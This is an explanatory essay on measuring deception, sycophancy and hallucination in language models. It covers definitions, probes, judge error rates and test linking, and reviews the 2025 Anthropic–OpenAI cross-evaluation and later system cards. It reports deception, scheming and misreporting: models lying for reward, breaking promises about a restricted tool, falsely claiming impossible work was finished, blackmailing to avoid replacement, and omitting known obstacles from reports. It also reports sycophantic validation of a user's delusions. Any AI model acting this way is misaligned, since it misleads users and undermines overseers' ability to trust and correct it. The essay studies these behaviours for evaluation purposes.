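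### Thormann's argument about honest mistakes

In *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, Thormann argues that definitions of deception that leave out the deceiver's beliefs and desires can't reliably separate it from error. In one example, Mary's phone shows Tuesday on a Monday. She tells John to hurry to their Tuesday seminar, he mocks her for getting the day wrong, and she shows him the phone to make him stop. John ends up falsely believing it is Tuesday, but Mary has only made a mistake, because she believes it too.

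Two behavioural definitions wrongly count Mary as deceptive. The philosopher Christian Tarsney calls a statement deceptive if it tends to move people away from what they would believe with all the relevant information and time to think. Leonard Dung requires behaviour that causes false beliefs and occurs because those beliefs serve the system's goals. Mary meets both definitions, since John's false belief spares her further mockery. A chatbot also meets both if it has learned from internet forums that there is a seahorse emoji and cites a forum post to convince a doubtful user. Thormann acknowledges that Tarsney was defining deceptive statements and Dung a minimal capacity to deceive, and that neither offered a full account of strategic deception.

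Thormann's own definition uses simplified versions of belief and desire. These are internal states whose function is to produce, together, behaviour that brings about what the system "desires" if what it "believes" is true. Even a thermostat has them, in the form of a temperature reading and a target. Strategic deception also requires the system to represent the claim as false, have the goal that the listener accept it, and represent its own behaviour as a way to achieve this. Mary doesn't qualify, because she believes that it is Tuesday, and neither does a thermostat, because it doesn't represent what anyone else believes.

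This is convincing as an argument about what the word should mean. But behaviour can still be evidence of internal states, just as Putnam's doctors could diagnose polio from symptoms, so evaluators don't necessarily need to look inside the model. Mary would stop saying that it was Tuesday if someone corrected the date on her phone, and an honest chatbot would start to mention the crash if the dealer corrected the records. A chatbot that lied for the reward already had correct records, and would change its answer if the reward disappeared.

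Smith and colleagues recommend experiments of this kind. They describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. If it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, it is probably repeating a learned habit rather than trying to change the owner's mind.

A skilled enough deceiver poses a more serious problem, because it could give the same false answer under neutral questioning and under pressure, and MASK would then count it as honest but mistaken. Smith and colleagues point out that questioning a model is unreliable when the model is keeping up a lie. They are less worried about sycophancy, because they think evaluators can readily measure it from behaviour and train it away, while a strategic deceiver might try to defeat the measurement. This overstates how easy sycophancy is to measure, given how much the tests for it disagree, but the contrast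 with strategic deception seems right.

Thormann therefore wants researchers to look for the relevant states inside models, but so far this approach still depends on behaviour. One common tool is a probe, a small program that learns to classify a model's internal activity from examples that people have labelled honest or deceptive. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack the examples of strategic deception needed to check a probe, because labelling an example as deceptive raises the same questions about belief and role-play.

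Existing probes also make basic mistakes. In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested two probes on honest text that resembles deception, such as sarcasm, an actor's rehearsal and the translation of somebody else's lie, and the probes often flagged it as deceptive. DeLeeuw and colleagues adjusted internal features of a Llama model with labels such as "tactical deception", but the model kept lying about its faction, although the same technique did stop it from mentioning bananas. Thormann accepts that researchers have not yet shown that models choose their outputs based on a representation of how those outputs will affect a listener's beliefs, so this definition can't yet produce scores.

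### The case for staying with observable behaviour

Thormann quotes Tarsney's reply that a system able to talk voters into supporting an authoritarian is dangerous "regardless of what's going on inside its head". The buyer of the crashed car is no better off if the chatbot was merely mistaken. Shi and colleagues add that the same false claim about a food supplement could come from ignorance, a trained habit of agreeing, or a goal such as keeping the user engaged. They think researchers can first recognise the claim as misleading and then investigate its cause.

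Behavioural measures can also be useful in training. Abdulhai and colleagues trained a small Llama model to reduce belief misalignment in the house sale. It scored 0.11, against 0.49 for a standard version of the model, without anyone having to settle whether it had beliefs. (Its success at the sales task fell too, from 0.53 to 0.40.)

But the cause of a misleading reply matters to whoever has to fix it. The dealer could prevent the honest error by correcting the records, and the lie told under instruction by withdrawing the order, but neither would help with the lie told under an incentive. The dealer could not work out which fix to try from a single rate of misleading replies.

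Gupta, Nutter and colleagues propose matching each claim to the kind of evidence behind it. Behavioural evidence shows how often a model does something in a stated setting. Functional evidence shows that the behaviour has a harmful effect, such as misleading real people. Causal evidence shows why the behaviour happens, and requires experiments that rule out other explanations. They complain that readers often take "deception" as a claim about motives when a study has measured only a rate. Under their proposal, MASK can support the statement that a model contradicted its own neutral answers under pressure in 30% of examples, but calling all of those contradictions lies requires evidence about intent.

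They also ask researchers to define deception by observable criteria, such as output that systematically makes an evaluator less accurate, or false statements that increase reward while the model has access to the correct information. The car chatbot's honest error and its misleading omission could both meet the first definition, but neither meets the second. Observable criteria make a definition easier to apply, but researchers still have to choose which criteria to use.

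These checks are needed even when judges agree closely. One benchmark, DeceptionBench, reported that its automated scoring agreed with people 97.1% of the time, but Gupta, Nutter and colleagues found that 18% of its prompts lacked the facts needed to establish what was true.

Critics of such demands point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries have delayed regulation by calling for more evidence. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues answer that behavioural evidence is already enough to justify monitoring, outside evaluation and incident reporting. They object only to describing uncertain findings as settled. This distinction seems reasonable, since a regulator can investigate a model that often misleads people without first deciding whether it intends to.

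Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, applied a similar standard to seven assessments of strategic deception. They rated four as weak evidence of deception, one as weak evidence against it and two as speculative, mostly because the scenarios were artificial or gave models strong hints. The systems date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the review is more informative about methods than about current models. They still recommend that regulators favour behavioural tests of deception over asking models about themselves.

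### What a hallucination rate leaves out

Companies and testers often present a low hallucination rate as a sign of honesty. A hallucination is a false answer that a model states as fact. If the model believes the answer, it isn't lying by Ren and colleagues' definition, but a model that guesses when it could admit ignorance presents its guess as knowledge. Even this fairly simple behaviour has no single rate. Suppose two models each face 100 questions and may decline to answer.

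| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 70 | 40 |
| Wrong | 18 | 20 |
| Declined | 12 | 40 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 18% | 20% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions answered | 20% | 33% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 60% | 33% |

Model A has a lower rate than model B by the first two calculations and a much higher rate by the third. A person who will act on whatever the model says is better served by A, because a smaller share of its answers are wrong. The third calculation measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it doesn't produce the right answer, which is closer to measuring honesty. But it can make a very reliable model look terrible. A model that gets 99 questions right, gets one wrong and never declines has a hallucination rate of 100%.

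Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, uses the third calculation. If a model with a rate of 60% on this calculation answered 80% of the questions correctly, 12% of all its responses would be wrong, and if it answered 40% correctly, 36% would be. A rate of 60% therefore does not mean that most of a model's answers are false.

None of these rates measures whether a model knew it was guessing. Evaluators could find out more by asking each question several times, as Ren and colleagues do to establish what a model believes. If a model gives a different wrong answer each time, it probably had no belief to report and should have declined to answer. If it gives the same wrong answer every time, it is more likely to be mistaken, and training it to admit ignorance may not help until it can tell that it is wrong.

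## When two scores can be compared

Two testers could report hallucination rates of 18% and 60% for the same model because they calculate the rate differently. Chouldechova and colleagues start from mismatches like this to work out when scores can be compared. They write about red teaming, but most of their argument applies to any behavioural score.

### What a score estimates

Statisticians call the exact quantity someone wants to know the *estimand*, and they call the number they calculate from data an estimate. The hospital's estimand might be how often patients will talk its chatbot out of a correct answer over the next year, and the 15% from its test conversations is an estimate of that.

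Chouldechova and colleagues explain the difference with a drug trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the standard one. These figures describe only the patients in the trial. To call the new treatment superior, the researchers have to assume that future patients would respond similarly and that three-year survival is the right measure, when side effects and cost may matter too. Comparing two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one would be unfair however many patients were in the trial.

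On this account, a comparison is sound if it meets two conditions. First, the estimands must be worth comparing for the claim someone wants to make, which Chouldechova and colleagues call *conceptual coherence*. Second, each score must be a valid measurement of its own estimand. The hospital meets the first condition if it estimates the same quantity for two chatbots and that quantity matters for choosing between them. It meets the second if the test conversations resemble its patients' conversations and the judge scores both chatbots accurately.

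Neither condition requires the two scores to come from the same procedure. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of measuring toxic speech in Canada, where an evaluator needs one definition of toxic speech but different prompts and judges for English and French. Scores from the same procedure can also fail to be comparable. If a developer trains a new version of a model on a benchmark's own questions, running the benchmark again won't show whether the model has improved. Another example is the two laboratories that both reported 20% with the any-change rubric.

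The prompts alone can violate the second condition. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts that an earlier study had used as requests for political activities that OpenAI's policy forbids. They judged that answering would clearly break the policy for only one prompt, while seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable. By that count, a model that answered all ten would have looked much less safe than it was.

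One model's scores on different topics may not be comparable. If a model gives in to pressure on 40% of medical prompts and 20% of legal ones, the medical prompts may simply apply more pressure. The comparison would be reasonable if both sets were random samples of what users really ask, because the scores would then show how often the model gives in during ordinary use.

### Repeated tries

Evaluators often send each prompt several times because a model's replies vary, and must then combine the results. In a hypothetical example, two models each fail in 5% of their replies. One has a 5% chance of failing on each reply, whatever the prompt, while the other always fails on the same 5% of prompts and never on the rest.

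If the evaluator sends each prompt 20 times and reports the share of replies that fail, both models score 5%. If a prompt instead counts as failed after any failure in 20 independent tries, the erratic model scores

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

and the consistent model still scores 5%. Real models would mostly fall somewhere between these extremes, so a reader who knows only that 5% of replies fail can't work out the other score. The evaluator would have to publish the results for each prompt.

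The share of failed replies suits someone who wants to know what a typical user will see. Counting a prompt as failed if any reply fails suits a company whose software agent repeats a task every day, when a single deceptive report could do serious damage. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that mixed the two methods. One success rate was based on a single response per prompt, and the other counted a prompt as a success if any of 392 responses succeeded.

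### Mistakes by the judge

Even with a perfectly clear estimand, the judge will make mistakes. Its *sensitivity* is the share of real failures that it catches, and its *specificity* is the share of acceptable replies that it passes. The score to expect is

reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Suppose a model is sycophantic in 10% of its replies, and a strict judge and a lenient judge score the same transcripts.

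| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Failures caught, per 100 replies | False alarms, per 100 replies | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.90 | 0.95 | 9 | 4.5 | 13.5% |
| Lenient | 0.70 | 0.99 | 7 | 0.9 | 7.9% |

If two laboratories published these figures for two models, readers would think one model was far more sycophantic than the other. Publishing each judge's overall accuracy would not help much, because the strict judge grades 94.5% of replies correctly and the lenient one 96.1%.

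Publishing the sensitivity and specificity would help, because anyone can then solve the equation for the true rate:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is 0.085/0.85 for the strict judge and 0.069/0.69 for the lenient one, both of which equal 10%. So laboratories with different judges can have comparable scores, provided each has checked its judge against reliable human verdicts. Such verdicts may be hard to get for sycophancy, since the human raters in *FIGS* often disagreed. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents, 26 of which gave no measure of agreement between raters that allows for chance. Caban chose the papers to cover known kinds of failure, so the share in the whole field may differ.

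False alarms matter most when the behaviour is rare, as we hope serious deception is. If a model deceives in 1% of its replies, the strict judge flags 5.9% of them, and about five in six of the flagged replies are honest. If another model deceives twice as often, the judge flags 6.7% of its replies, so the two scores look almost the same.

### When the errors depend on the model

A judge that is better than chance and has the same error rates on every model should still put the models in the right order. The strict judge would report 13.5% for a model with a true rate of 10% and 15.2% for one with a true rate of 12%, shrinking the gap from 2 percentage points to 1.7.

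Now suppose the model with the true rate of 10% has a warm style, which the judge sometimes mistakes for flattery, and the model with the true rate of 12% is curt. The judge's sensitivity is 0.90 for both, but its specificity is 0.95 for the warm model and 0.99 for the curt one. The warm model scores 13.5% and the curt model 11.7%, so the more sycophantic model looks better, even though the prompts, rubric and judge were the same for both.

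Chouldechova and colleagues cite a reversal that may have arisen this way. In one set of tests, a rule-based judge found harmful compliance in 24% of cases for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An AI judge found it in 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. If both judges were meant to apply the same criterion, at least one must have made different errors on the two models.

Psychologists call the missing condition *measurement invariance*. Sühr and colleagues give William Meredith's definition from 1993:

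F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the score, ξ is the trait, g is the test taker's group, and F is the distribution of scores. This means that once someone knows how sycophantic a model is, learning which company made it should not change the score they expect. One weaker version, *metric invariance*, requires only that the score depend equally strongly on the trait in every group, so the baseline can differ between groups. A developer could use a judge with only this property to compare how much two models had improved, but not to decide which was more sycophantic to begin with.

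Invariance can also fail for a single prompt. Suppose one company trains its model to send all medical questions to a doctor. On a prompt where the user disputes a diagnosis, that model never caves in, because it never gave an answer. Its good result reflects the company's policy on medical advice. Testing specialists call this *differential item functioning*, and they look for it by comparing people of equal ability from different groups. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) points out that this is difficult for benchmarks in several languages. The language itself affects how well models perform, so it is unclear what would make two groups of results equal in ability. Sycophancy tests have a similar problem. To match models that are equally sycophantic, evaluators would need a measure of sycophancy they already trusted.

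A cruder check is to find out how large a difference the procedure produces on its own. *Lost in Translation* (2026) does this for bias scores in different languages by measuring the difference when the language stays the same. A laboratory could likewise run one model twice with reworded prompts, and treat gaps between models as uninformative unless they were clearly larger than the gap between the two runs. This would catch noise, but not a judge that consistently favours one company's style.

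### Measured effects of judges, wording and format

How much the judge affects a score depends a good deal on which model's responses it is judging. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six models' responses to 400 harmful requests and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge them under 12 versions of its instructions, all with the same definition of harm. DeepSeek V3's rate of harmful responses ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across the versions, while GPT-4.1's stayed between 3.2% and 5.2%. Much of the variation came from phrasing alone. Of the versions that gave the judge a persona, the strictest called it a "seasoned content safety specialist".

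Requests about copyrighted text account for most of this. Their rate varied by up to 39.6 points between versions, while no other category's varied by more than 5.4. Whether a loose paraphrase of a song counts as harmful is a matter of opinion, so the judge had to supply part of the definition, as it does with unearned praise. DeepSeek V3 ranked worst under all 12 versions, but models with similar rates, such as GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 itself, sometimes changed order. Zhang had no human verdicts for comparison, so we can't tell which version was most accurate.

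*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested ten models as judges by having them mark 600 answers right or wrong. Changes to the judge's design rarely affected its accuracy, but more detailed instructions lowered its leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching to another model changed leniency by up to 56.1 points. The same problem arose in the invented example, where the strict and lenient judges were nearly equal in accuracy.

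Laboratories can't assume that a larger or newer judge is better. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared Qwen3 models of increasing size and successive MiniMax releases as judges. Only the step from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up brought a robust improvement. Taking several verdicts from the same judge added little when its errors were correlated, as expected if it repeats the same mistake.

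A judge may also fail to apply the rubric. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 judges definitions of safety that differed from their defaults, and found that the judges were generally unlikely to change their verdicts to match. This is a problem for anyone who writes a definition for a special purpose. The hospital's rubric, for example, may define sycophancy as giving up correct medical answers, while its judge continues to penalise compliments.

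Flaws in a rubric can change models' scores without changing their ranking. Some medical rubrics bundle several requirements into one criterion, such as a reply having to mention both a side effect and a follow-up visit. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) reports that splitting these criteria and regrading the same responses moved scores by up to 15.9 points on the affected conversations, but left six models in the same order. Someone choosing between those models could therefore have ignored the flaw, but scores from the old rubric can't be compared directly with scores from the new one.

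The clearest evidence on sycophancy itself is about answer format. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) gave five models the same 70 sycophancy questions with and without options to choose from. Each model answered every question twice in each format, and the table gives the share of responses that were *not* sycophantic.

| Model | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 60.0% |
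| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1% | 75.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1% | 48.6% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1% | 53.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0% | 29.3% |

GPT-5.2 leads Claude Opus 4.6 by 15 points on multiple choice and trails it by 15 points on open questions. Seventy questions is a small sample, but a 30-point swing is hard to attribute to chance. Gringras suggests that showing models the sycophantic option in multiple choice may make them more likely to choose it, whereas in the open format they write their own reply. The scoring also differed, since a program scored the multiple-choice answers and an AI judge graded the open replies. The judge may therefore account for part of the gap, and may have graded some models more leniently than others.

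No standard correction for format would fix this. Open questions raised scores by an average of 19.6 points for sycophancy and 4.8 for social bias, but lowered them by 9.2 on a test of general knowledge. Gringras also tested models inside a *scaffold*, software that divides a question among several calls to the same model and combines the results. On a larger set of sycophancy questions, the scaffold increased sycophancy by 16.8 points in Claude Opus 4.6 and reduced it by 18.8 in Llama 4.

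### Linking one test to another

If two laboratories won't adopt one procedure, they might convert one laboratory's scores to the other's scale, as people convert Celsius to Fahrenheit. Statistical methods for doing this go by the general name of *linking*, and school testing has used them for about a century. The simplest kind matches averages and spreads:

y = μ_Y + (σ_Y / σ_X)(x − μ_X)

Here x is a score on test X, y is the matching score on test Y, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation (a measure of spread) of a group's scores on each test. A score one standard deviation above average on X matches the score one standard deviation above average on Y.

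Anyone can do this arithmetic for any two tests, even a reading test and a mathematics test, as the National Research Council notes in *Uncommon Measures* (1999). The converted score may not mean anything, however. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, lists six requirements for *equating*, the strongest kind of link, which makes scores interchangeable. The right-hand column shows how they apply to sycophancy.

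| Requirement | For two sycophancy tests |
|---|---|
| Same construct | Both use the same definition of sycophancy |
| Same conditions | Both use the same settings, answer format and scoring |
| Equal and high reliability | Repeat runs are equally consistent on both, and very consistent |
| Equity | A developer has no reason to prefer one test |
| Population invariance | Any group of models yields the same conversion |
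| Symmetry | Converting a score there and back returns the original |

Moses describes these requirements as aspirations that no real pair of tests meets perfectly. Different versions of one exam, written to the same plan, come close. Existing sycophancy benchmarks do not meet the requirement in the first row of the table.

*Concordance* is a weaker kind of link, for tests with different content but similar uses. The best-known example links the SAT and the ACT, the two main American college entrance exams. In one such table, mathematics made up a quarter of the summed ACT score and half of the SAT score, and largely for that reason the conversion differed for men and women. A concordance is therefore reliable only for groups like the one that produced it. In *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, Dorans and Holland (2000) proposed measuring how much a conversion varies between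 groups to check whether two tests can be equated.

Scores on the two tests must also be strongly correlated. If the correlation is ρ, knowing a student's score on one test reduces the uncertainty about the other by a fraction 1 − √(1 − ρ²). Moses cites a recommendation to publish a concordance only if the correlation is at least 0.866, which halves the uncertainty. Even ELEPHANT's two indirectness scores, which correlate at about 0.85, fall just below this threshold, and its two validation scores, at −0.14, fall far below it.

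### What happened with American school tests

In 1997 President Clinton proposed voluntary national tests in reading and mathematics. Opponents suggested that statistically linking the tests states already used might serve the same purpose, and Congress asked the National Research Council whether this was feasible. Its committee concluded that the full range of state and commercial tests could not feasibly be put on one scale, and that reducing the number of tests would not necessarily help unless the remaining ones were very similar.

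The committee had evidence from earlier attempts to link tests, described in *Technical Aspects of Links*, a chapter of the National Research Council's *Uncommon Measures* (1999). The most ambitious was the Anchor Test Study of the early 1970s, which linked eight commercial reading tests. It tested about 200,000 students to establish national norms and used 21 more groups of about 5,000 to connect the tests. The links worked reasonably well for tests with similar content. They worked about equally well for boys and girls, but not equally well across racial groups. The tests had changed by the time the results came out, so the study was obsolete.

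A later study linked North Carolina's mathematics test to the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test that samples students across the country. The link predicted statewide results with only modest error. But it needed adjustments of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations that differed by ethnic group, so it was unsuitable for predicting an individual student's score. The difference between predicting group and individual results matters for AI because nearly everyone who reads a sycophancy score wants to know about an individual model.

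Links also become less accurate over time when one test has consequences and the other doesn't. In Kentucky and North Carolina, scores on the state tests rose somewhat faster than scores on the federal one, probably because teachers adapted their lessons to the state tests. A link from before that change would overstate how well later students would do on the federal test. A link between two sycophancy benchmarks would become inaccurate in the same way if developers trained against the better-known one.

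### Shared prompts and reference models

Linking should be easier for AI in one respect, because a model can take any number of tests and start each one fresh, while students get tired and few can sit every test. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) describes using about 3,500 to 4,700 models, depending on the benchmark, to put separate sets of questions on one scale. Those benchmarks tested ability, though, and sycophancy benchmarks have covered far fewer models.

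In an invented example, laboratories A and B each run the same 25 reference models through their own sycophancy tests. The models average 20% on A's test, with a standard deviation of 8 points, and 35% on B's, with a standard deviation of 16. A's new model scores 12% on A's test, which is one standard deviation below average. The matching score on B's test is 35 − 16, or 19%. B's new model scores 25% on that test, so A's model appears less sycophantic.

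That conclusion depends on how closely the reference models' scores on the two tests correlate. If the correlation is only 0.5, the best prediction for A's model on B's test is 35 − 0.5 × 16, or 27%, with a typical error of about 14 points, so A's model no longer appears better. If the correlation is 0.95, the prediction is about 20%, with a typical error of 5 points, so A's model is probably better, but the laboratories couldn't be sure.

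*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) estimates that a simpler task, detecting a 10% departure from a link between benchmarks, would require 23 to 31 shared reference models, on favourable assumptions about noise and spread. It recommends choosing the models deliberately, from several families and across the whole range of scores. Models with downloadable weights would suit this best, because a company can't change or withdraw the copies that laboratories already hold. However, they may be a poor guide to the leading commercial models, just as a link based on one group of students can fail for another.

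Both laboratories could also add the same set of prompts to their tests, as exam boards do with shared questions. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) describes building such a set from prompts on which at least one model in a reference panel gives mixed results, since a prompt that every model always passes can't distinguish between them. The set would need new prompts if future models fell outside the panel's range, and developers could train on the shared prompts once they became public. If each laboratory runs the shared prompts with its own system prompt and judge, a difference in results could also come from the procedures rather than the models. If the laboratories agree to run the prompts in exactly the same way, they could compare the models directly on this small common test.

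The easiest step is for two laboratories to each judge a few hundred of the other's transcripts, which would show how much of the gap between their scores comes from the judges. Exam boards use a similar method when they worry that this year's essay markers are more lenient than last year's. They have the new markers grade some of last year's essays, which Moses calls trend scoring. Exchanging transcripts would not correct for differences in prompts or settings. For that, the laboratories would have to run both models through one procedure, which requires access to each other's models. Anthropic and OpenAI arranged such access for a joint exercise.

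## What laboratories report and what happened when two tested each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran behavioural tests on the other company's public models, and on their own for comparison. They tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem before they reply. All six are now out of date, so the exercise matters mainly for its methods.

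Each company relaxed some of the safety filters around its models so the tests could run. The results therefore describe the models themselves, not products such as ChatGPT, which can add their own instructions and filters. When the companies published their findings in August, OpenAI (2025) said it wasn't aiming for exact comparisons, partly because each company knew its own models much better than the other's.

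### How Anthropic scored sycophancy

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. The researchers wrote about 250 seed prompts, short instructions that each described a situation for an AI auditor to create. The auditor, a variant of Claude Opus 4 that doesn't refuse requests, played the user, wrote the tested model's system prompt and made up the output of any software tools. Each score is an average over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. Claude Opus 4 was the judge. It wasn't told which model it was grading, though in rare cases the model named itself.

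Sycophancy here mostly meant excessive agreeableness and praise. The judge gave a separate score for encouraging delusional beliefs. In one conversation, the auditor played a cancer patient who suspected an oncologist of poisoning them, and the story grew to include several murders and organised crime. Under a system prompt that stressed empathy, o3 validated these fears throughout and never suggested the patient might be paranoid. Even so, o3 did best overall, and Bowman and colleagues found that the other five models all had some trouble with sycophancy.

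The most extreme cases were especially common in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1. The model would usually question the user's delusion at first and suggest getting help, then start encouraging the delusion after the user had ignored this for a few turns. A test that stopped at the first reply would have passed many of these conversations.

The same auditor and judge failed to produce usable scores for deception. The deception scenarios involved several conflicting incentives, and the auditor often didn't set them up as planned, while the judge lost track of the consequences of the model's actions. The transcripts with the highest deception scores were more convoluted than worrying, so Bowman and colleagues published no numbers for deception.

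Anthropic also ran OpenAI's models in text-only software it had built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of all transcripts. Most often, the model claimed to be using a tool and then ended its turn without calling it. A judge might easily mistake that for lying about work, though the unfamiliar format almost certainly caused it. Bowman and colleagues don't think these errors changed the sycophancy results much, which seems right, since praising a user requires no tools.

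### Whether the differences between models are real

Bowman and colleagues warn that "absolute values are not meaningful", because the scores depend heavily on what the auditor happened to probe from a fairly arbitrary set of seeds. They add that clear differences between models generally reflect perceptible differences in behaviour. The warning is correct, since doubling the number of seeds about delusional users would probably raise every model's score. But the seeds also determine how much each situation counts towards the average, so a different set could change how the models rank too.

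In one test, OpenAI told models to act as a mathematics tutor who guides students without giving away the answer, then tried to talk them out of it. OpenAI found that o3 and Sonnet 4 did best but had different weaknesses. Sonnet 4 was better than o3 at resisting appeals to authority or pity, such as a message from a programme director or a student with an urgent exam, but it was more likely to accept claims that the tutoring rules had just changed. Which of the two scored higher would therefore depend on how often the test used each tactic.

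In its half of the exercise, Anthropic partially checked its findings on misuse, meaning help with harmful requests, using a second auditor based on Sonnet 4. This auditor investigated each model 50 times without seeds, mostly by holding many short conversations. OpenAI's models again looked somewhat more willing to help with misuse, but o3, which had done better than the Claude models on many of the earlier tests, no longer did. The auditor, the length of the conversations and the judge had all changed, so we can't tell which of them explains the different result for o3.

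Using a Claude model as the judge could favour Claude models. Hiding a model's name does not hide its style, and a Claude judge might rate Claude's way of comforting people as appropriate. Favouritism can't explain why o3 did best on sycophancy, because it would have worked against o3, but it could still affect a close comparison between Opus 4 and GPT-4.1. An easy check would be to have an OpenAI model score the same transcripts, and then have people read the ones on which the two judges disagree.

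The reasoning settings also differed. Anthropic tested its own models with extended reasoning turned off, while o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, so some of o3's lead may come from reasoning. OpenAI mostly tested the Claude models with reasoning turned on, so "Claude Opus 4" refers to slightly different systems in the two reports.

The number of conversations also makes the scores look more precise than they are. If the 1,250 conversations were spread evenly over 250 seeds, there were five per seed, and conversations that start from the same seed tend to turn out alike. Statisticians allow for this with

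effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of conversations, m is the number per seed and ρ is how strongly conversations from one seed resemble each other. If ρ were 0.5, the 1,250 conversations would be worth about 417 independent ones.

I think the claim about differences holds for large gaps, such as the one between o3 and the other models on sycophancy, at least in long and rather strange conversations like these. Bowman and colleagues also read many transcripts themselves, so they didn't rely on the judge alone. The claim doesn't justify ranking models whose scores are close, and the researchers say that precise comparisons were not their priority.

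### What OpenAI found when it tested Claude

OpenAI tested whether models follow the right instructions when instructions conflict, whether they resist jailbreaks (attempts to talk them out of their safety training), how often they hallucinate, and whether they scheme. It did not test Claude for sycophancy, so Anthropic's sycophancy scores could not be compared with results from a second test.

One hallucination test asked for facts about real people, and another, SimpleQA, asked short factual questions that its makers had designed to be hard for ChatGPT. The models could not search the web. The Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's models nearly always attempted SimpleQA's questions. On SimpleQA, o3 and both Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers.

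That result can make either company look better, depending on the measure. o3 and the Claude models were about equally reliable on the questions they answered. The Claude models do better if wrong answers are counted as a share of all questions, or of the questions a model didn't get right, because they declined to answer so many. But they also gave fewer correct answers than o3.

The grading was sometimes odd. When asked for the title of the second video uploaded to YouTube, Opus 4 replied that this was difficult to identify because some early videos had been deleted or made private, and the grader marked the answer correct. Sonnet 4 replied that it had no reliable information, and the grader counted this as a refusal. After accounting for the automatic grader's mistakes in one of its jailbreak tests, OpenAI found that the Claude models did about as well as o3.

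To test for scheming, OpenAI worked with Apollo Research, an outside testing group, on 13 simulated tasks. In one, an agent has to promise its supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that using it would produce a much better result. In another, the agent gets an impossible programming job and may falsely claim to have finished it. OpenAI defined lying as providing information the model knows to be false, despite having access to sufficient information. Like the earlier benchmarks that give a model the relevant facts, this definition avoids having to ask the model what it believes.

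OpenAI ran each task 100 times and averaged the scheming rates across the 13 tasks. o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest average rates, and Opus 4 did worse with reasoning than without it. A model that always schemes in one task can have the same average as one that occasionally schemes in all of them, so OpenAI also reported how many tasks had rates of exactly zero, below 5%, and below 50%.

The two companies' models scored almost the same on scheming, but this is hard to interpret because OpenAI had developed nearly all the tasks to catch its own smaller reasoning models. For example, two equally good models might each fail 10 of 100 draft scenarios, with two failures in common. If the first model's developer kept only the ten scenarios its own model failed, that model would fail all ten and the other would fail two. The real bias was probably much smaller, since OpenAI built the tasks against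 o3-mini, an older model that wasn't in the comparison. But if o3 and o4-mini shared its weaknesses, the near tie understates how well they did.

Anthropic had the same problem in reverse. Its best-known scenarios, in which a model may blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, were designed around Claude's known faults. Anthropic also had to modify them for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which then blackmailed in 9% and 1% of runs. Bowman and colleagues say these figures aren't comparable with the other models' results. They recommend using the scenarios to prove that models will do such things under some prompts, not to measure which model is worse.

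### What the companies' own reports count

Outside such exercises, people mostly learn about a model's behaviour from its *system card*, the report a developer publishes with a new model. The words "deception", "honesty" and "sycophancy" mean different things in different cards.

OpenAI's recent tests of deception concern whether a model is open with the user about its work. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) lists two tests, "Coding Deception" and "Broken Search Tool", under the heading of avoiding deceptive interactions with users. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 2026) uses the name "Blocker Deception" in place of "Coding Deception", and the new name also appears in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026). Comparing the scores from September to November requires knowing whether OpenAI changed the test or only its name.

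These tests can affect whether a model is released. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it was more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests the model had not accurately disclosed what it had done. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 instead. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the two versions of GPT-6.2 were also "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra. Both comparisons are with OpenAI's own earlier model, which may be enough for deciding on a release but doesn't help someone choosing between GPT-6.2 and Claude.

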